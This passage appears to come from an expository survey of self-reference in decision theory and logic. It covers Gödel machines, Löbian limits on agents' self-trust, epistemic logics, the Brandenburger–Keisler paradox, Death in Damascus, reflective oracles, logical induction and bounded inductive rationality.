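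A comparison of this kind can be easier to prove than safety. Suppose the rewrite speeds up some arithmetic and leaves the proof searcher alone. The machine will accept later rewrites based on the same kind of proof whether or not it makes this change, so uncertainty about those proofs affects both options and may partly cancel out. The uncertainty doesn't cancel out if the rewrite replaces the searcher with a faster one. Much of the benefit would then come from later rewrites that the new searcher accepts, and to prove that those rewrites will be beneficial in general, the machine would need to know that what the new searcher proves is true.

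The Gödel machine doesn't have to weaken its axioms, as the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's descending chain do, but it misses every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Its guarantee also depends on its axioms being true, which its designer has to judge from outside the system.

### Relaxing the axioms of belief

The tiling approach changes what an agent accepts about its proofs, while Ahrenbach changes the logic of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach does this because the standard systems include some of the principles that, by Löb's theorem, lead to contradictions.

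| Logic | Subject | Principles that cause the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Whatever one knows is true. If one doesn't know something, one knows that one doesn't. |
| Hintikka's S4 | Knowledge | Whatever one knows is true. If one knows something, one knows that one knows it. |
| KD45 | Belief | Beliefs are consistent. One has correct beliefs about what one does and doesn't believe. |

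S5 has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so the agent knows "if I know P, then P" for every P. S5 also implies that when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. So if the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies, and she knows every P, true or false. In KD45, the agent believes that her beliefs are consistent, so by the theorem she believes a contradiction, but the logic also implies that she doesn't. Ahrenbach says that such logics "crash".

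The obvious defence is that these logics can't express self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that this makes them unsuitable for human-like agents, who can clearly think about such sentences, and adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define "it is common knowledge that P" as equivalent to "P, and everyone knows that it is common knowledge that P".

The example of common knowledge is weaker than it looks, because logicians regularly add common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. Its definition only requires people to know more. The sentence in Löb's proof is different, since knowing it would help to make it false if P is false. The argument from what people can think about is stronger, although one could treat a logic without such sentences as a useful simplification.

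Ahrenbach offers two replacement systems that avoid the obstacle. Ahrenbach also considers dropping the principle that knowledge is true, but leaves this for future work because it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. Positive introspection is easier to give up. This is the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, and likewise for belief. It already fails for people, and the derivation of Löb's theorem doesn't work without it.

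For knowledge, though, giving up positive introspection isn't enough to avoid contradiction. Take a sentence K equivalent to "Ann doesn't know K". If Ann knew K, K would be true, so she wouldn't know it. Hence she doesn't know K, which makes K true. We have now proved K, so if Ann knows everything that the logic proves, she knows K. This contradiction, a version of the knower paradox, doesn't depend on positive introspection. A logic of knowledge that allows such sentences has to restrict either the principle that knowledge is true or the principle that agents know every theorem.

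Relaxing these principles also doesn't help the dam program. Someone designing a logic of belief can choose whether to assume that believers notice their beliefs, but PA proves □A → □□A for the ordinary definition of provability, so the corresponding principle isn't optional there.

A machine can keep more of its self-trust if it gives up some knowledge of its own construction. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. A later result shows that a truthful machine can know exactly which program it is if it doesn't have to know that it is truthful. (In both results, the machine knows each instance of the claim about its truthfulness or program, but not a single general statement.) It is therefore coherent to suggest, as Paul Benacerraf did, that a person might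 be a machine without being able to find out which one.

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Two players can get into a similar difficulty through their beliefs about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, consider this sentence:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. If Bob's only beliefs about Ann are that she will choose heads and that she is rational, then his assumption is that both are true, and each one alone is only a belief.

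The sentence can't be true, because it leads to a contradiction whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is right, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then what she takes him to assume is wrong, so she does believe it is wrong.

This informal argument relies on Ann's view of her own beliefs, but the formal version uses only each player's beliefs about the other. Each player has a set of possible states. In each of her states, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible. She believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes the statement if, in addition, she considers possible every state of his in which it is true. The same conditions and definitions apply to Bob's beliefs about Ann.

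Let D be true of a state of Ann if, in every state of Bob that she considers possible, Bob rules out her state. Bob is then wrong about her, as far as she can tell. Suppose that in state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. Suppose D is true of x. Take any state y of Bob that x considers possible. By the definition of D, y doesn't consider x possible. But in y, Bob assumes D, so y considers possible every state in which D is true, including x. That is a contradiction.
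2. Suppose D is false of x. Then x considers possible some state y of Bob that considers x possible. In y, Bob assumes D, so D is true in every state that y considers possible, including x. That is also a contradiction.

So Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player assumes it in some state. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, the standard logical language with "not", "and", "every" and "some", plus symbols for what the players consider possible. Every model therefore has what they call a hole, a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other player never assumes. At least one of six fairly simple statements is always a hole. The six include "Bob rules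 out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

Counting rules out finite complete models if players must be able to assume any set of states. In one of Brandenburger and Keisler's examples, Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Each has two strategies and two types, and a player's type determines what the player believes. Bob therefore has four states and fifteen non-empty sets of states, but Ann's two types can assume only two of those sets. If we give Ann fifteen types, she has thirty states, and Bob needs over a billion types to assume every set of them. Infinite models could have enough types for all the statements in a language, since a language may have far fewer statements than there are sets of states, but the proof with D shows that these models have holes too.

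Several weaker requirements can be met. In some models, the players can believe, though not assume, every possible statement about each other. In others, Ann can assume everything about Bob, as long as Bob isn't required to be able to do the same. Both players can even assume every possible statement in a language that has the belief and assumption operators but no "not". The paradox therefore depends on having two players, strongest beliefs and negation.

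This matters for backward induction. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, who developed the approach based on strong belief, derived the backward-induction outcome from a complete model, so they in effect had to restrict the language in which players form their beliefs. Without such a restriction, an analyst can describe possibilities that the players can think about but never assume. Brandenburger and Keisler regard this as a basic limitation in the analysis of games, because denying the players the analyst's tools seems arbitrary. But the missing belief is about what the other player believes, and the theorem doesn't stop Ann from knowing which strategy she will choose.

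The paradox doesn't depend on the sentence about Ann and Bob referring to itself. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "All the later sentences are false." None refers to itself, yet there is no consistent way to decide which are true. Karimi constructs a similar version of the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox and formalises it in a logic that includes time. Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, gives another version and constructs a model in which the paradoxical statement is true. The model uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, so the players can have the impossible beliefs only if the logic allows contradictions.

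## A prize placed where the agent is least expected to look

Many of the contradictions so far arise because an agent must either accept or reject a statement about its own choice. An agent with degrees of belief can instead believe the statement to some degree. Suppose Ann may open one of two boxes. A predictor has worked out how likely she is to open each one and has put $100 in the box she is less likely to open. If both are equally likely, the predictor tosses a fair coin to choose the box. Ann knows all this.

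If Ann is certain that she will open the left box, she can infer that the money is in the right one, which gives her a reason to open that one instead. Likewise, if she is certain that she will open the right box, she has a reason to open the left. Let *p* be the probability that she opens the left box. If *p* is above 1/2, the money is on the right and she finds it with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is below 1/2, the money is on the left and she finds it with probability *p*. At exactly 1/2, each box is equally likely to hold the money, so she has no reason to favour either, and her chance of winning reaches its maximum of one half.

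The coin toss matters because if the predictor always put the prize in the left box when there was a tie, and Ann knew it, a probability of 1/2 would undermine itself too.

If Ann's choice is deterministic and the predictor can calculate it, an outside analyst may deduce that she will open an empty box, even without knowing which. Yet opening the other box would cause her to get $100, because the money is already inside. Whenever one box looks better to Ann than the other, her modelling shifts her expectations about which she will open.

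### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a grimmer version in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells the man he will come for him the next day. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on very good predictions made weeks earlier. The man survives only if the listed city is the wrong one. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as the book had predicted.

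Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city he chooses. If he is certain he will choose one city, causal decision theory advises him against it. Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because each city gives him a 1 per cent chance of survival on the supposition that he chooses it, so he may choose either.

If the man thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, each has a causal value equal to a 50 per cent chance of survival. But he knows his chance of surviving is only 1 per cent, because the book probably names whichever city he ends up in. Ann is better off than he is when she is equally likely to open either box, since her predictor knows only how likely she is to open each one. To match her, the man would need to toss a coin whose result couldn't be predicted when the book was written.

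### Deliberation that settles

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that changes the agent's probabilities for her own acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, states the basic rule. The agent's probability for an act rises while the act has a higher expected utility than the alternative, falls while the act has a lower one, and stays the same when the two are equal.

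With causal expected utility, this rule leads the man towards 50 per cent confidence that he will go to Aleppo. Suppose he starts at 80 per cent. His chance of survival then looks 59 percentage points higher in Damascus. If he lowers his confidence by a quarter of the current difference each time he reconsiders, it falls from 80 to 65, 58 and 54 per cent, and approaches 50. If he instead became certain each time that he would go to the city that looked better, he would switch back and forth forever.

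The resting point can differ from one half. Suppose survival has a value of 100 and the ride to Aleppo has a value of −10. The causal values of going and staying are then equal when the man is about 45 per cent confident that he will go. At that point causal decision theory permits him to go, although he expects Death to find him either way. Evidential decision theory recommends staying, because that avoids the unpleasant ride.

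James Joyce, following Skyrms, argues that a fully rational choice must use all the information that deliberation can provide. This rules out acting on the man's first calculation, but at the resting point he still has to go to one city or the other, and the theory gives him no reason to prefer either.

Huttegger applies deliberation to Newcomb's problem, using an agent who follows evidential expected utility. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had argued that such an agent would end up taking both boxes, because her self-awareness would remove the evidence her act gave about the prediction. In Skyrms's model, however, she may get stuck. While she is undecided, the correlation between act and prediction is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. The correlation weakens as she becomes more certain, until the two options have equal value and she stops, almost sure she will take one box.

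Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop thinking while her act still gives her evidence about the prediction. In his model, the correlation keeps fading even when the options have equal value. Taking both boxes then becomes better, and she ends up certain that she will do so. He limits the claim to agents who expect to be fully effective. The claim also requires one option to be better once the correlation is gone, which isn't true in Damascus or for Ann's two boxes.

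These models need a value for an act even when its probability is zero, where the usual conditional probability is undefined. Huttegger uses the limit of the conditional probability as the act's probability approaches zero. This makes the mathematics work, but the value is a stipulation about the act, not something the agent has discovered.

### Reflective oracles

In deliberational models, the modeler has to specify how the prediction depends on the agent's probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead treats the agent and the predictor as programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle about each other. The oracle takes a program M and a number *p* and indicates whether M outputs 1 with probability above *p*. M may use the same oracle.

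For programs that always halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability below *p*, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third condition blocks the diagonal argument. Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answers "yes", the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so the answer is also wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, because reversing a fair coin toss leaves the odds the same. The probability is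 then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

An oracle for the halting problem never answers at random, so it can predict ordinary programs but not all programs that consult it themselves.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They consider complete lists of proposed odds, with one entry for each question to the oracle and one for each program's output. Each list is used to work out corrected lists. In these, a program's output odds follow from its next step of computation, and the oracle's odds follow from the three conditions. A reflective oracle corresponds to a list that is among its own corrections.

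If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at the threshold, its corrected odds would jump from 0 to 1 there, and there might be no match, as happened with the voters who reacted abruptly to a published forecast. Allowing any odds at the threshold fills the gap. An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a match. It requires every list to have at least one permitted correction, any mixture of two permitted corrections to be permitted, and the limit of any sequence of permitted corrections to be permitted.

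### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the expected utilities of the first and second acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. It is above one half exactly when the first act is better, so the agent does the first act if the answer is "yes" and the second if it is "no". If the acts are equally good, the oracle answers at random and the agent follows that answer.

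Suppose Ann is an agent of this kind, and the predictor is a program that asks the oracle whether she is more than 50 per cent likely to open the left box. The predictor puts the prize in the right box if the answer is "yes" and in the left box if it is "no". Let *a* be the probability that Ann opens the left box, and *s* the probability that the prize is there.

1. If *a* is above 1/2, the prize is certainly on the right. Opening the right box is then better, so *a* is 0, which is a contradiction.
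2. If *a* is below 1/2, the prize is certainly on the left, so *a* is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So *a* is 1/2.
4. If *s* were above or below 1/2, one box would be better and *a* would be 1 or 0. So *s* is 1/2 as well.

The oracle therefore has to break the predictor's tie with even odds, so the coin toss in the original story no longer needs to be assumed separately. Separate calls to the oracle are statistically independent, so the predictor can learn Ann's odds but not which box she will open. Chance, rather than an incompleteness theorem, keeps Ann from learning this in advance too, though she can find her odds to any precision by asking the oracle about different thresholds.

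Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, because each takes only actions that are best given the probabilities of the others' actions. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If there are several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play, and nothing in the players' own reasoning explains why they play that one.

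They compare this with Joyce and Gibbard's idea of self-ratification. An act ratifies itself if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent treats her doing it as evidence. For Ann, choosing either box fails this test, but tossing a coin passes.

This approach assigns a value to acts the agent never takes, but only because it assumes a program that calculates what each act would cause. For Ann's boxes, that program leaves the prize where it is and changes only her act. For Alice and Sue, it holds Sue's odds fixed, so both defect. A defender of functional decision theory would want a different program, and the oracle can't determine which one is right.

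### What remains uncomputable

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. However, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right odds, though the program can't in general tell how close its latest guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents with more than two possible actions.

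Their main subject is a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some positive probability, or "a grain of truth", to the strategies actually in use. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research institute at Oxford, explained that this condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a player who considers a given list of strategies is usually not on the list. Adding it creates a new best reply that is also missing.

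The class of strategies that a program can compute with one reflective oracle avoids this regress. It includes every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class itself. Wyeth and colleagues show that players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, players who care little about the future end up choosing almost evenly between heads and tails.

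Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that this kind of learning fails if someone adds a small random amount to each payoff. The two acts then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise, and any player who could predict the other would exploit the prediction. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class contains only countably many strategies and games, so it doesn't allow such arbitrary changes. They add that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the result depend on exact ties.

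The result also requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify when the players are people. They think it makes more sense for a single agent that predicts itself. They apply it to Self-AIXI, an agent that evaluates its next act by predicting its own later acts instead of planning them.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers prediction alone. An ideal predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses isn't computable, and giving it a stronger deterministic oracle only recreates the problem at a higher level. With a reflective oracle, the class of hypotheses can contain its own best predictor. Kusum shows that this predictor can also learn a rule that covers only part of its data, even if no program could generate the rest. For example, it can learn that every second digit repeats the one before.

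The predictor gives every finite series of observations a positive probability, so it always has a definite forecast of what would follow. If an agent used it to forecast the results of its acts, the agent would get a forecast even for an act it never did, but no observation would ever correct that forecast.

### Logical induction

Reflective oracles give exact probabilities that no computer can calculate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up exactness at any particular time for an algorithm that can run, though far too slowly for practical use. The algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, as a slow theorem prover produces new proofs.

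They describe the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A set of prices is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose the market priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for many remote digits. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader could keep selling such shares and make an average of 20 cents on each. So unless there is some fast way to predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates them.

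Some sentences are never proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their price would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable. Shares in a sentence like Gödel's would then be worthless. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with the proofs so far. In each assignment, one share in A and one in "not A" are together worth exactly $1, so their prices add up to about $1 even if neither sentence is ever proved.

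A sentence can also refer to its own price. For each day, take a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price stayed noticeably below 50 cents, each day's sentence would be true, and a trader could profit without limit by buying. If the price stayed noticeably above 50 cents, each sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach 50 cents. Each sentence is still true or false, depending on which side of 50 cents its price falls, but traders can't exploit this because their orders have to change gradually as the price changes.

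If Ann opened the left box exactly when such a market priced "Ann opens the left box" below 50 cents, the market's estimate would settle near one half, even though each choice was deterministic. She would do well against a predictor that relied on that estimate. But a predictor that could calculate the exact price could work out her choice and leave her with an empty box every time.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later prices. Roughly, on the supposition that it will give a sentence a probability above 80 per cent next year, it now gives that sentence at least about 80 per cent. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference between present and later prices. This trust is only approximate and doesn't require a proof of the reasoner's own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. The trust also needs a gradual threshold, because a sentence equivalent to "my price next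 year will be below 50 cents" is false on the supposition that its price will be above 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. An agent could use the algorithm's probabilities to compare acts, but the probabilities for an act's consequences can be wrong if the agent never performs it. Suppose traders bet on what Ann gets if she takes the 10 dollars, and the market cancels their bets if she doesn't. If the market price is so low that she never takes the 10 dollars, the market cancels every bet, so nobody loses money by being wrong. Random exploration would settle some of these bets, but it wouldn't help at the troll bridge.

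### Learning from options actually tried

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent only by rewards it has received. In their example of the difficulty, an agent can take either a sure 50 cents or a second option that pays a dollar if the agent's program takes the 50 cents in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and therefore that the other option was better.

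Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

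In the five-and-ten problem, repeated many times, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 10 dollars. If the agent's estimate stayed at 5, it would have to test this hypothesis and find that the reward fell short of the promise, but taking the 10 pays 10 dollars in every test. So the agent has to raise its estimate to 10, and by the first requirement it must then earn 10 on average. It therefore ends up taking the 10 in almost every round.

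The same argument applies to the sure 50 cents. A hypothesis that recommends it and promises 50 cents is always right, so the agent must eventually earn at least that much on average. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time. It never has to decide whether the second option "would have paid" a dollar, because the theory defines rewards only for options taken.

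If this agent repeatedly faces Ann's two boxes, and the predictor can calculate its choices, every box it opens is empty. If it can also take a sure $30, it learns to do so. If it can choose a box by tossing a coin, and the predictor can't foresee the toss, it learns to earn at least $50 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues don't require an agent to randomise unless that is one of its options. They reject the common standard of minimising regret, which compares an agent's rewards with those of other options, partly because minimising regret can lead an agent to earn less.

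One can build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small regular allowances let every hypothesis bid again. Running the auction takes only slightly more computing time than running the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the standard within the same time limit as all the hypotheses it considers.

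In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box because that has paid well. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle on defection or many other patterns, so the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the agents' long-run action frequencies approach the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium.

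Like random exploration, the tests may not reveal what reward an option would give if it were the agent's settled choice. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. If a choice comes up only once, the agent has no earlier tests to learn from. In any single round, the theory does not assign a reward to the option the agent turned down.
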